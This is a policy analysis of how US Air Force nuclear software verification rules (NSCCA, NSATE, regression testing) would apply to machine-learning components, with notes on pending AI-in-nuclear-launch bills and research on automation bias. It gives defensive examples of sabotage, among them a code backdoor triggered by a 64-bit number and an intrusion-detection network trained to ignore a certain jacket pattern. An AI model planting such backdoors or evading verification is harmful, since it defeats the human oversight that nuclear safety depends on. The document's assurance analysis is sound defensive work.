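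The texts differ most clearly on a design that gives the crew only a veto. The Air Force wants a person to start the signal, not merely have a chance to stop it, whereas a diplomat could argue that a crew with a veto has "control". Of the political texts, section 1638 comes closest to the Air Force's position because it calls for positive action.

The Air Force criteria are also easier to enforce. They apply to every program, whether or not anyone calls it AI, and a system that violates a mandatory criterion needs a formal deviation. But they bind only organizations that work on Air Force nuclear weapon systems, and the Air Force can rewrite them without asking Congress. They also apply too late to protect the President from bad advice. If an AI system misread radar data and the President ordered a launch as a result, crews could carry out the strike while following paragraph 8.11 perfectly.

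Three Democratic senators introduced bills in 2026 that would turn some of the political promises into law, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorize a nuclear launch. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict AI in the deployment of nuclear weapons and require senior approval for some "high-consequence actions". Adam Schiff's HALO Act would write into law a ban on removing humans from decisions about nuclear use. MeriTalk reports that Pentagon policy already includes this ban, so for nuclear weapons the bill would mainly stop the department from dropping it on its own authority.

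A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the committee's vote did not make them law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include safeguards in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027.

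If Slotkin's ban became law, its effect on weapon design would depend heavily on the meaning of "authorize". In ordinary speech, the President authorizes a launch, but the Air Force manuals also use "authorization" for the function of a coded lock, which software may help carry out. Suppose a machine-learning component inside the lock checked whether a code was genuine. The ban would not apply to that component under the ordinary meaning, because the President would still have made the decision, but it would make the component illegal under the technical one.

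## Deciding how deeply software must be verified

Once an examiner knows what a program can do to a critical signal, they must find out how thoroughly the program must be checked and who may check it. The Department of the Air Force's software manual, 91-119, has three levels of verification.

Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) is the deepest level of verification. It requires an outside team to check that the software does its job and nothing else, and to search for sabotage. Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) also requires an outside team, which checks that the software meets its safety requirements but assumes that any faults are honest mistakes. In nuclear safety regression testing, the developer usually reruns its own tests after a change.

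The Air Force Safety Center decides which level to require. The conditions for each level are guidelines worded with "should", so the center has some freedom to depart from them.

### Choosing the level

It is easiest to start with NSCCA, because it includes everything in an NSATE. A component that meets the conditions for both should therefore get an NSCCA. The guidelines call for one if the component does any of the following:

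- It initiates, affects or validates a critical signal.
- It shares a memory partition, unpartitioned memory or a programmable logic chip with software that affects a critical signal.
- It is solely responsible, without any human involvement, for the weapon system's security or for protecting it from abnormal environments.

A program would need an NSCCA if it alone decided whether an intrusion alarm was genuine, but NSATE would be enough if a guard reviewed every alarm. Neither requirement applies to a security system that the National Security Agency has certified.

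The conditions for requiring an NSATE are more varied. Software needs one if it carries target data within the aircraft or missile, supplies navigation information, or passes on critical signals and was written specifically for the weapon system. Many test programs also need one, such as those that check a critical component before installation or imitate a weapon. A program that loads critical software needs one if the design does not protect that software with encryption or a similar method.

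A navigation source may be exempt from NSATE if the weapon system combines it with an independent source that works differently, such as radar alongside inertial sensors. But the program that combines the two would most likely need an NSCCA, because an error in it could affect navigation validation.

Regression testing is for updates to software that does not normally affect critical signals but might do so through an unexpected interaction. It also applies when the developer has to rebuild critical software without changing its source code. In that case, the developer should show that the critical part is identical to the certified version.

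The table applies these guidelines to the invented aircraft from the earlier section on critical signals. The entries are inferences, since the Safety Center would make the actual decisions.

| Component | Level at first certification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit program that writes the prearm command | NSCCA | It understands the command |
| Weapons computer program that interprets the command | NSCCA | It understands and validates the command |
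| Maintenance log in the same memory as the interpreter | NSCCA | A fault could overwrite a command |
| Maintenance log on its own processor | None, but regression testing may follow updates | It has no direct route to the command |
| Converter that passes on the encrypted command | NSATE | It carries the command but cannot usefully alter it |
| Test set that checks the weapons computer before installation | NSATE | It could pass a faulty critical component |

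Moving the maintenance log to another processor takes it from the heaviest level of verification to the lightest, even though its code stays the same. This gives designers a strong reason to separate critical software from everything else.

The converter is harder to classify if it also carries the safing command, because its software would then count as nuclear critical. But the NSCCA guideline refers to software that is critical because it "impacts or initiates" a signal, while the NSATE guideline explicitly includes software that passes on safing commands. A converter that could only block a safing command might therefore need only an NSATE. A stricter examiner could argue that blocking a signal impacts it, so an NSCCA would be required.

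Designers can also reduce how much they have to prove about a complicated program. The manual suggests placing a small, simple device between the main processor and a critical function. The processor regularly sends the device a "keep alive" message, and if the messages stop, the device deactivates the function and returns the system to a safe state. Examiners can then rely less on the operating system never freezing.

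### What an NSCCA team does

To work out what to check, the team first takes the safety requirements that the program's certification plan assigns to the software and turns them into high-level goals called nuclear safety objectives. It then breaks these down into nuclear safety requirements specific enough to test. For example, the objective "prearm only on human intent" might produce the requirement "send no prearm command while either consent switch is open". The team must show that its objectives cover every assigned requirement, and that each objective and detailed requirement has a source.

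An NSATE team may use the developer's requirements and test procedures. An NSCCA team must write its own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions, and it is apparently not allowed to see the developer's versions until it has finished. Otherwise, it might look only where the developer had already looked.

The Department of the Air Force requires the Safety Center to approve the verification plan before the team carries it out. The team assembles its own tool chain, the compilers and other programs that turn source code into software a processor can run. It should use the same tools as the developer but get them from the original suppliers. If a saboteur had altered the developer's copy of a compiler, the team's clean copy would produce a different result.

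Under paragraph 4.4.3.1, the team should then evaluate the software at the source code level, and all source code, including code generated by another program, should be "intelligible and easily audited". The team should also use design documents and models, but not as the sole basis for its evaluation.

The audit rule uses "should", but a related rule requires the program office to give the team all the data it needs to verify that the software fully complies with the surety requirements. The results should show that the data allowed a conclusive answer. A program office that delivered unreadable code could have trouble meeting the data requirement even if it treated the audit rule as advice.

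Reading the code matters because testing can easily miss sabotage. Suppose someone hides an instruction in the weapons computer that prearms the bomb whenever a maintenance message contains one particular 64-bit number. Trying all of the roughly 18 quintillion possible numbers at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years, but a reviewer reading the code might notice the instruction in an afternoon.

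Testing still has a large role because, according to the manual, running the software is more likely than analysis or inspection to reveal anomalous behavior, particularly in complex systems. The test data must represent operational use, including the environments in the stockpile-to-target sequence. For the final round of testing, the team must use hardware equivalent to the production version, or a simulation it can show to be equivalent.

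The most demanding requirement is that the software perform only authorized functions, when it receives authorization, "and nothing else". A few tests can show that the prearm command works when both crew members consent. To show that nothing else can produce the command, the team has to account for every path through the program that leads to it. This is much easier if the critical software is small and separate from other programs.

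Finally, the team should compile the audited source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the product the developer delivered. A single unexplained difference could mean that the audited program is not the one that will control the weapon. The comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same result. This is one reason to forbid just-in-time compilation, which translates parts of a program while it runs. The manual rejects it because the translated program can vary from one run to the next.

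The comparison would not detect a compiler that a saboteur had altered at the supplier, because the developer and the team would both receive the altered version and their results would match. The team can look for this kind of tampering by translating the compiled program back into readable instructions, which the manual recommends "as necessary".

A saboteur might also attack the verification itself, for example by changing a test so that it always passes. An NSCCA team must therefore use special security measures and keep its code, tools and procedures in a system where nobody can forge a change or deny making one. NSATE teams follow ordinary industry practice for both.

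### Keeping the verifiers independent

For both NSCCA and NSATE, the verification team must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The team and the developer may not belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they may not share a manager below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency.

A developer must wait at least three years before hiring a former member of the verification team to work on the same program. If the program's latest release cycle, the time between its last two operational releases, was longer than three years, the wait is the length of that cycle. The developer's company may still hire the person for other work.

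The bar works in only one direction, so it does not stop a verification team from hiring a former developer, who might then audit his or her own code. The requirement for technical independence might prevent such an audit. The rule seems meant mainly to keep the tests secret. Team members must also sign nondisclosure agreements, and the team may not share its methods, plans or configurations with the developer. A saboteur who knew the tests could write code that behaved correctly during all of them, and an honest programmer might concentrate on passing them and neglect other faults.

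Secrecy creates practical problems. The team and the developer may share a laboratory but not use it at the same time, and for an NSCCA, sharing also requires a justification and government-approved oversight. An NSATE team may borrow the developer's test procedures but cannot hand back the improved versions, so the developer might keep using a test that the team knows is weak.

The program office chooses the verification team and is also responsible for getting the system through certification, which could create pressure to choose a lenient team. To limit this risk, the Department of the Air Force requires the Safety Center to approve the choice and requires the team to send its final report directly to the center. The program office should also give the center a review of the team's work at least once a year.

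The manual justifies independent verification partly by citing civilian practice. It notes that American and European aviation regulators prescribe such techniques, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires independent verification of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants.

### The Minuteman software study

Concern about how the Air Force tested missile software goes back at least to the Minuteman program. In 1972, the Air Force hired Autonetics to study how developers had specified and tested the operational software of the Minuteman III missile since 1967. Autonetics had written the missile's onboard software, so it was examining its own work. For *Software Validation Study*, Brosius (1973) collected engineers' files and interviewed the people involved, often relying on their memories because the records were incomplete. He identified about 40 significant changes,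 problems or additions and traced 13 of them in detail.

Brosius called testing of the program itself, as opposed to the whole missile system, "unstructured, undisciplined, immeasurable, and marginally adequate for even current needs". He blamed a failure to identify objectives and a lack of formal structure. The developers relied heavily on tests of the complete system, which he warned might not be feasible in the future. He also concluded that the process had generally served a highly successful weapon. His criticisms are fairly credible because they came from inside the company, which had little reason to exaggerate them.

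The Minuteman computer would have made some of today's rules difficult to follow. Its programmers wrote in machine language for a rotating memory with very little space, so the software had few separate modules. That would have made it much harder to isolate critical software from the rest, as the Air Force now recommends.

NSCCA's formal objectives and traceable requirements address the weaknesses that Brosius found. This makes it plausible that NSCCA originated with Minuteman, but does not prove it.

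NSCCA was in use by 1995. Ippolito and Wallace (1995) reviewed eight techniques in *A Study on Hazard Analysis in High Integrity Software Standards and Guidelines*, a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that only NSCCA and two others had been applied specifically to software hazards. They called all three "relatively young and untried for software" and wanted more research into their usefulness, scope and cost effectiveness.

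The Air Force may later have treated NSCCA as one of several options. USAF's *MIL-STD-1822A* defines NSCCA much as the current manual does, but allows evaluators to check nuclear critical software through either NSCCA or independent verification and validation, a general engineering practice. The standard's definition of NSCCA covers unintended functions but does not mention deliberate sabotage, which the current manual makes a distinguishing feature of NSCCA.

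The 1973 and 1995 studies show why the Air Force might want a structured, independent check, but they are weak evidence of how well NSCCA works on a modern bomber or missile. They predate the current manual by decades, so they could not have tested its rules. The manual's verification chapters do not give a typical cost or duration, although an independent team, a separate tool chain and a full source audit are unlikely to be cheap.

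### Errors, certification and deviations

During an NSCCA or NSATE, the verification team must write a discrepancy report for every error it finds in the design, code or documentation of the version proposed for release. Each report should identify the nuclear safety requirement at issue. The Safety Center, or someone it appoints, judges whether each error affects safety, and the developer must fix or mitigate those that do. The Air Force can therefore certify software with known errors if none poses a safety problem. A program office should not submit a release with a known nuclear safety issue and promise to fix it later.

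A discrepancy report should not reveal how the team found the error. The team might tell the developer that the computer accepted a prearm command while one consent switch was open, but leave out the sequence of inputs that caused this. The developer may then take longer to find the fault. If an error looks like intentional sabotage, the team must report it directly to the Safety Center, so that the program office cannot withhold the report.

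According to USAF, the Safety Center sends a letter to the certification manager at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center once all the nuclear safety design certification actions are complete. The certified software should then appear on the Master Nuclear Certification List. The Department of the Air Force advises against combining certified and uncertified components in one application, because this makes it hard to tell why the software's list entry has changed.

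A program office that cannot meet a requirement in the software manual, or is unsure whether it can, should obtain a deviation through the process in the Air Force's 2020 surety instruction. The issue remains open to later scrutiny because, under the Department of Defense's 2014 manual, safety study groups are to identify any design criteria that a system does not meet or that officials have waived.

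### Changing certified software

When a program office modifies certified software that needs an NSCCA, the verification team must analyze every component that interfaces with that software. A ten-line correction to the weapons computer's software could require the team to examine the cockpit computer and the converter as well.

Regression testing is lighter because the developer, or another organization that the program office chooses, may do it with the developer's own tools. The tester must run all the developer's tests that check whether critical signals operate only with authorization, safing commands always work, and the updated software interacts correctly with critical software. The manual recommends testing at the interfaces between programs because tests of the whole system may miss errors at lower levels. This is nearly the opposite of the Minuteman approach, which relied heavily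 on testing the whole system.

Many commercial developers use continuous delivery, in which each change goes into service soon after it passes automated tests. The Department of the Air Force forbids this for any software that needs an NSCCA or NSATE, because it would bypass the independent team. The Air Force also does not certify pieces of nuclear critical software separately, since programs that are safe on their own may be unsafe when they run together.

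Continuous delivery may be acceptable for the remaining software if that software cannot influence the critical part. The critical software may send status information over a one-way connection but may not process messages or requests from frequently updated programs. In the invented aircraft, the maintenance log could receive a report that the strong link was closed but could not request one. Regression tests must run automatically on every release, and the program office should not cut them short to meet a deadline.

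The Safety Center can require an NSCCA or NSATE for unchanged critical software if enough changes have accumulated around it. A series of individually harmless updates could together change the conditions under which that software runs.

### Safety studies

A safety study group must review the complete weapon system even if its software has been certified. The group includes a member from the Department of Energy and Department of Defense representatives from the military departments, US Strategic Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Members must have extensive experience with nuclear weapon systems but no direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the one under study.

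| Study | Timing | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Before full-scale engineering begins | Find safety concerns while changes are still cheap |
| Preliminary | During development, if the military department wants one | Find deficiencies in the design |
| Interim | Optional, usually after significant changes | Decide whether the system can still meet the surety standards |
| Pre-operational | Early enough for safety rules to take effect 60 days before service | Decide whether the system meets the standards |
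| Operational review | In the second year, then at least every five years | Check the system in use |
| Special | After an accident, an unsafe finding or a major change | Investigate the particular problem |

During a study, the group watches crews operate the system and reviews unresolved findings from earlier studies, any analyses of inadvertent or unauthorized launch, and related software analyses. Software verification is therefore part of the evidence, but the group can reach a different conclusion about the whole system. A program might work as designed and still be unsafe if crews routinely used it in a way its designers had not expected.

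The group can conclude that the system meets the surety standards, that it does not, or that nobody can verify whether it does. Even after either of the last two findings, the group may draft safety rules that let operations continue with a known vulnerability, provided the rules make the system as safe as operational needs allow. If conditions are hazardous, the group's chair may recommend that operations stop immediately.

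The military department can reject the group's findings and recommendations, but it must give reasons. The Department of Defense's *Safety Documents Formats* (1996), part of an older manual, required the military department to explain in its report's executive summary any disagreement with the group about whether a system met the standards. The document also required the group to attach the opinions of members who disagreed with the majority. The current manual still requires the chair to record all opinions.

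A gap in software verification can therefore lead to a restriction on how crews operate the weapon. Suppose a study group could not verify that a maintenance program was unable to interfere with the prearm command. It might propose requiring crews to disconnect the maintenance computer whenever a weapon is aboard. The aircraft could then stay in service without changes to the program.

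## Classifying a machine-learning component

The Department of the Air Force's software manual, 91-119, does not mention machine learning, artificial intelligence or neural networks. An examiner therefore has to classify a component that uses any of these under the rules for ordinary programs. No public ruling on such a component has turned up, so the classifications below are inferences from the manual's text, and the Air Force Safety Center could decide otherwise.

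The planned new edition of the manual might settle some of these cases, but Segura's article about it does not name machine learning.

### Why learned parameters count as software

A neural network's weights count as software under paragraph 2.1.1.1, which covers external parameters, configuration files and data files. A vendor therefore could not avoid the rules by certifying only the short program that runs the network and calling the weights data.

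A neural network built into hardware gets the same classification as one stored in memory, because paragraphs 2.1.1.2 and 2.1.1.3 extend the manual to programmable logic devices and to custom chips with fixed logic.

The training records are harder to classify. They stay with the developer and affect the weapon system only through the parameters, so on a literal reading the parameters are software and the records are not. But a saboteur could change the network's behavior by altering the records. An examiner who wanted to see them could cite the rule that the program office must hand over all data needed for verification.

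Paragraph 2.2 limits the manual to software that handles data to target, authorize, prearm, arm, launch, release, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon, along with some facility and test software and any program that interfaces with these. The manual does not apply, for example, to a neural network that schedules a squadron's vacations.

### Networks on the path of a critical signal

Suppose a missile's launch equipment includes a neural network that reads an incoming emergency action message, recognizes it as a launch order and passes the authorization code to the launch lock. Because the network's purpose is to interpret a critical signal, it meets the first condition of the impact test in paragraph 3.2.1.1. That makes it nuclear critical software, for which paragraph 5.1.2.1 calls for an NSCCA, the deepest level of verification. If the network also started the launch, it would violate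 the Department of the Air Force's hardware manual, 91-118, which reserves that step for the authorization and launch control devices.

A network with a smaller role might only transcribe a noisy voice broadcast of the message. The crew would read the text, authenticate the order and enter the code by hand. Under paragraph 3.1.3, the path of a critical signal starts at human intent. If the crew expresses that intent by entering the code, the network comes before the path and needs no verification.

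However, paragraph 3.1.1 defines a critical signal as any action or transfer of information that intentionally contributes to activating a critical function, and a launch order seems to fit. The hardware manual also forbids a ground-launched missile system from holding enough information to generate a launch before the message arrives, so the message must supply information the launch needs. A cautious examiner would therefore treat the transcriber as critical.

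Crew consent is an easier case. If a network uses camera images of a pilot's hand to detect and report consent, it turns a human action into a critical signal. It therefore initiates the signal and needs an NSCCA, whereas a plain switch in its place would contain no software to verify.

The impact test refers to a "designed ability" to understand a signal, which fits machine learning badly. Suppose engineers train a network on recorded traffic, including prearm commands, to remove noise from the data link between two computers. The network might come to process those commands differently from other messages, although nobody designed it to. On a literal reading of the test, this ability would not count.

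The examiner would then have to determine, under paragraph 3.2.1.2, whether the component can alter the signal dangerously. A noise filter changes digits by design, so it has an impact unless the receiver can verify the message. If the receiver can, the filter probably needs only an NSATE, the lighter independent check, under paragraph 5.1.1.5.

That paragraph applies only to software developed specifically for the weapon system. An off-the-shelf filter would be exempt, although the Air Force advises buying such components in a way that protects the supply chain. Training the filter further on the weapon system's own traffic would presumably end the exemption, because the new parameters would be software made for that system.

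A network may also need an NSCCA because of where it runs, like the maintenance log in the earlier example. If a network that predicts engine wear shares a memory partition with nuclear critical software, paragraph 5.1.2.2 calls for an NSCCA of all its parameters, however many it has.

Many large networks run on general-purpose computers such as workstations or servers, which paragraph 9.6.2 forbids in components that affect critical signals. If an examiner found that a network on a workstation interpreted prearm commands, an NSCCA would not be enough, and the program office would have to redesign the system or obtain a deviation. The manual recommends limiting general-purpose computers to tasks such as running test equipment and checking security credentials.

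A network that monitors the weapon's circuits and automatically makes the weapon safe when it finds a fault also needs an NSCCA, because the safing command is a critical signal. If the same network only lit a warning lamp, it would probably need an NSATE under paragraph 5.1.1.3, which covers software that checks components during operation.

### Navigation sources

An image-matching network compares pictures of the ground with a stored map to work out where an aircraft or missile is. Because it supplies navigation information, it normally needs an NSATE under paragraph 5.1.1.2. The manual allows two exemptions, and the program office should record its reasons for using either one.

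Paragraph 5.1.1.2.1 exempts a source that can only veto. Suppose the network blocks a bomb's release when the ground below does not match the planned approach, but plays no part in navigation validation. If the network is wrong, the crew may be unable to release a weapon they should release. Chapter 7 of the manual treats such a failure as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem.

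The fault-detecting network described above also acts only to stop a weapon from being used, but it needs an NSCCA because a weapon that should be safe may remain prearmed if the network fails to send a safing command. If the navigation veto fails to act, the aircraft still has all its other controls on release.

Image matching combined with inertial sensors, which track position by measuring acceleration and rotation, would seem to qualify for the other exemption, for independent sources (paragraph 5.1.1.2.2). The software that combines them would still most likely need an NSCCA.

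An example shows why so much depends on the combining software. Suppose the inertial system has a typical error of 400 meters and the image matcher has one of 100 meters. A common method weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. If *x*₁ is the inertial position along the route and *x*₂ is the image matcher's, the combined position is

*x* = (*x*₁ + 16*x*₂) / 17.

Suppose the network mistakes one bend in a river for another and reports a position 8.5 kilometers from the true one. Even if the inertial position is perfect, the combined position is wrong by 8 kilometers, so the second source has barely helped.

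A better program would compare the two positions before averaging them. With these typical errors, the positions should rarely differ by more than about 1.2 kilometers, which is three times the square root of 400² + 100² in meters. A gap of 8.5 kilometers would reveal a fault, although comparing only two sources would not show which one was wrong. In a guided missile, the program would not need to identify the faulty source, because the hardware manual requires the missile to inhibit its nuclear yield if it cannot validate its navigation.

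The program office also has to show that the sources are independent. To save time, an image-matching network might search only the part of the map where the inertial system places the aircraft. If the inertial system had drifted by 20 kilometers, the network would search the wrong area and might report the closest match it found there. The two sources would then agree on a false position. Two networks that used different cameras but the same faulty map could also fail together.

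The exemption would not cover a network that itself confirmed that a weapon was heading for its authorized target. Such a network would validate a critical signal, so it would need an NSCCA under paragraph 5.1.2.3, even if it used the same image-matching technique.

### Intrusion detectors

Suppose cameras around a weapons storage area feed a neural network that distinguishes people from deer and moving branches. If a guard checks every alarm, the network would seem to fall under the NSATE rule in paragraph 5.1.1.4 rather than the NSCCA rule in paragraph 5.1.2.4, which covers software that is "solely responsible" for security.

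But the guard reviews only the alarms. If the cameras record 10,000 movements a day and the network raises 20 alarms, nobody looks at the other 9,980, which would include any intruder the network classified as a deer. An examiner could argue that the network acts alone in those cases and needs an NSCCA. The program office could reply that paragraph 5.1.2.4 applies only "without any human interaction", and a guard does interact with the system. The wording favors the program office, but the examiner's reading better fits the rule's purpose.

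The word "solely" is also hard to apply. A storage area has fences, locks and patrols too, so hardly any detector is solely responsible for its security. Two automatic detectors that shared the job without a guard would fit neither paragraph as written. The Safety Center would presumably require at least an NSATE for them, since it would make little sense to verify them less than a detector with a guard.

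The exemption for security systems certified by the National Security Agency also covers those certified by another government agency, if the Safety Center accepts the certification. A network inside such a system would depend on the certifying agency's review.

### Facility software

The hardware manual uses the term "essential facility systems" for building systems that directly affect the four surety standards. They include lightning protection, electrical power, fire protection, security and blast containment. Paragraph 2.2.2 of the software manual covers software developed specifically to control them, but it exempts three kinds:

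- Software built into a commercial device, if every identical device has the same software and nobody can modify it without the manufacturer's authorization.
- Software that has been on the market for at least five years under a commercial or common open-source license, possibly in different versions.
- Software whose failure cannot harm safety under the surety standards, because other features protect the facility.

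The first two exemptions also require the facility to use the product as its makers intended.

A commercial smoke-detecting camera with a fixed neural network could qualify for the exemption for built-in software. It would lose the exemption if a base retrained the network on footage of its own bunkers, because its parameters would then differ from those of other cameras of its type. Cameras that kept learning in service would also lose it, because each would gradually diverge from the others.

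The five-year exemption could cover a neural network that is only a month old, because a company could replace all of a network's parameters every year and still sell the product under the same name. The exemption makes sense for a conventional program that changes gradually, since users have probably found many of its faults. The program office should submit an analysis of the software's suitability, which gives the Safety Center a chance to notice that a network has been replaced.

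The hardware manual requires essential facility systems to perform their safety functions automatically, so a designer could not qualify for lighter verification by having a person approve each activation of the sprinklers. If a network alone detected fires and started the sprinklers, it would probably need an NSCCA because it would be the sole protection against an abnormal environment. Adding a separate manual switch might bring the network under the NSATE rule instead, because a person could then intervene.

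The hoist monitor described at the start of this report warns a maintenance crew that a motor is wearing out. If the Safety Center treated the hoist as an essential facility system, the monitor would probably need an NSATE, since it helps people keep a weapon from falling. If the hoist's brakes could hold the weapon after any motor failure, the program office could instead claim the exemption for software whose failure does no harm.

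### Fault classifiers in test equipment

Before technicians install a weapons computer, a test set might record the computer's electrical signals and use a neural network to classify it as healthy or faulty. If the computer is a critical component, the network needs an NSATE under paragraph 5.1.1.3.7. Paragraph 5.1.1.3.5 would also apply if the network could wrongly pass a part that makes the weapon safe. A network that imitated a warhead during tests would also need an NSATE, under paragraph 5.1.1.3.6.

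The hardware manual exempts depot and intermediate-level test equipment from certification if the unit that uses the tested item verifies the item's critical circuits again before using it with nuclear weapons. A fault classifier at a depot might therefore not need certification, while an identical one at an operational base would.

Paragraph 5.1.1.3.8 of the manual calls for an NSATE when a program office updates test software, unless the update changes only constants that affect the limits of a test. This exception was probably not written with retraining in mind. The parameters of a frozen network are all constants, so a developer might claim that retraining never triggers a new NSATE.

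The hoist monitor's formula, *s* = 0.8*v* + 0.05*t* − 6, shows why this claim is weak. At 40 degrees, the monitor warns when vibration exceeds 5 millimeters per second. Changing the 6 to 6.4 raises that limit to 5.5 but leaves the test otherwise the same. Changing the 0.05 to zero also alters only one constant, but it creates a different test, because the monitor then ignores temperature and warns only above 7.5. Retraining a large network would usually change far more than a limit, so it should normally require a new NSATE.

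### Planning and advice before the crew acts

A note to paragraph 3.1.5.6.2 exempts aircraft mission planning software, so a neural network could choose a bomber's targets and routes without any verification under the manual.

The exemption treats entering the target data as human intent, which is easy to accept if an officer reads one set of coordinates and types it in. It is less convincing if the planner produces a file with 16 targets and 300 route points, and the officer loads it with a single click. The officer has still entered the data, and the note does not require anyone to check it.

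Once the target data is in the aircraft, it counts as a critical signal and the exemption ends. Under paragraph 5.1.1.1, a program that carries target data through the aircraft needs an NSATE, even if it only copies the exempt network's output. If the planning network ran on board and could change a target after the crew entered it, the network would need an NSCCA.

A warning network might check whether a bright spot in a satellite image is a missile launch, and another program might recommend a response to the President. Both would run before the human action that starts the path of a critical signal, so they fall outside the manual, however much they influence the decision. Rules on nuclear command and control might cover them, but many of those rules are classified.

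An advisory network inside the weapon system could fall under the manual even if it could not send a command. Paragraph 2.2.1 covers software that handles data to monitor the use of a weapon, which would include a network that summarized a bomb's condition for the crew.

### Whether human involvement justifies lighter verification

The manual is workable because it draws a strict boundary at human intent. An examiner can start at a consent switch, follow the signal to the strong link and list every component on the way. Tracing backward from the switch would have no obvious end, because the crew acts on an order, the order depends on the President's judgment, and that judgment may depend on satellites, intelligence reports and telephone calls. The Safety Center, which certifies weapon systems, could hardly certify all of those.

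The boundary also rests on the assumption that people add something useful, and some evidence suggests that trained people do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In May 2025, they asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target in a hypothetical scenario. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The cadets were less prone to bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries, and they trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

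This is encouraging but limited evidence for the Air Force's approach. The cadets were volunteers, the survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Their answers may not predict how a guard would behave after six months of watching uneventful camera footage. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training caused the difference.

Other research suggests that human review can become a formality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable view of AI. The task was very different from guarding weapons, but the effect of effort seems relevant because a guard can dismiss an alarm with one click, while investigating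 it may mean sending out a patrol.

More accurate systems may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a network is wrong in 1% of cases and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so that 10 cases in 10,000 go wrong. If a better network is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, but the reviewer becomes complacent and catches only 30% of the errors, 7 cases in 10,000 still go wrong.

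People can also reject correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Adding a person therefore does not always reduce total errors.

These findings count more against the security rule than against the boundary at human intent. The boundary determines which organization must examine a component, and other rules can still apply to a network outside the manual. The security rule allows less thorough verification of the same component because a person is present, but it sets no standard for how much time, information or independence that person must have.

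The rule has another weakness, because an NSATE does not look for sabotage. Suppose someone trained an intrusion detector to ignore anyone wearing a jacket with a particular pattern. The guard would receive no alarm to review, so even a perfectly attentive guard could not make up for the lack of a search for sabotage.

Supporters of the rule could reply that other guards and sensors might still catch the intruder, and that an NSCCA of every camera would cost too much. That is reasonable if those other protections do not depend on the same network. An examiner could ask for evidence that they do not, and for the results of a trial in which guards had to catch planted errors, including intrusions that raised no alarm. The manual does not require such a trial, but the Safety Center can choose to require an NSCCA if the human review proves weak.

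### The classifications side by side

The designations and verification levels below are inferences from the 2022 edition of the software manual. They cover only the verification each component would need, and a component may still fail it.

| Component | Designation | Verification | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that interprets a launch message | Nuclear critical software | NSCCA | It understands a critical signal (3.2.1.1, 5.1.2.1) |
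| Network that recognizes crew consent | Nuclear critical software | NSCCA | It initiates a critical signal (5.1.2.1) |
| Fault detector that can send a safing command | Nuclear critical software | NSCCA | The safing command is a critical signal (3.1.5.7, 5.1.2.1) |
| Engine-wear predictor in shared memory | Not critical by function | NSCCA | It shares a partition with critical software (5.1.2.2) |
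| Image matcher used alone | Navigation source | NSATE | It supplies navigation information (5.1.1.2) |
| Image matcher combined with inertial sensors | Navigation source | Possibly none | The sources are independent and use different phenomena (5.1.1.2.2) |
| Software that combines navigation sources | Probably nuclear critical software | Most likely NSCCA | It affects navigation validation (5.1.1.2.2) |
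| Navigation network that can only veto release | Negating input | None | It plays no part in navigation validation (5.1.1.2.1) |
| Intrusion detector with a guard | Security software | NSATE | A person takes part (5.1.1.4) |
| Intrusion detector acting alone | Security software | NSCCA | It is solely responsible for security (5.1.2.4) |
| Fault classifier for a critical component | Test software | NSATE | It checks the component before installation (5.1.1.3.7) |
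| Commercial smoke detector with a fixed network | Exempt facility software | None | All identical devices have the same software (2.2.2.1) |
| Aircraft mission planner | Exempt planning software | None | The operator enters the target data (3.1.5.6.2) |
| Missile-warning classifier or presidential adviser | Outside the manual | None under this manual | It acts before human intent (3.1.3, 3.2.1) |

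## Whether a machine-learning component could be certified

A small neural network whose parameters never change could probably meet most of the software rules in Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119, but one that keeps learning in service could not. An examiner would still struggle to show that the fixed network does nothing beyond its authorized job. These judgments are inferences from the manual.

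### One small network

Suppose a guided missile's warhead can arm only after the missile confirms that it will land inside its authorized target area. Engineers train a network to make this check from five readings: height, speed, angle of descent, distance to the target and sideways error. The network has six layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a learned constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A final step combines the last layer's 50 outputs into one score, and the missile issues the navigation validation signal if the score is above zero.

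The network has 13,101 parameters: 300 in the first layer, 2,550 in each of the next five, and 51 in the final step. They would fit in about 52 kilobytes of memory. Because the network initiates a critical signal, it needs an NSCCA, the deepest level of verification.

| Requirement in Manual 91-119 | Frozen network | Network that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, C or C++ (9.2.2) | Met if engineers export it to one of these languages | Same |
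| Same memory layout in every run (9.2.5) | Met | Possible |
| Deterministic execution (8.2.1.4) | Met if the arithmetic always runs in the same order | Doubtful, because the same readings may later give a different answer |
| Single-purpose components for critical signals (8.2.8) | Met | Met |
| Only certified configurations in service (8.3.3) | Met | Not met after the first update |
| No ability to modify its own instructions (8.4) | Met | Depends on whether parameters are instructions |
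| Requirements traced to the lowest unit of software (8.2.1.1) | Disputable | Disputable |
| Source that auditors can easily understand (4.4.3.1) | Met for the code, not for the parameters | Same |
| No unused code (8.15.1) | Met, but the usual test reveals little | Same |
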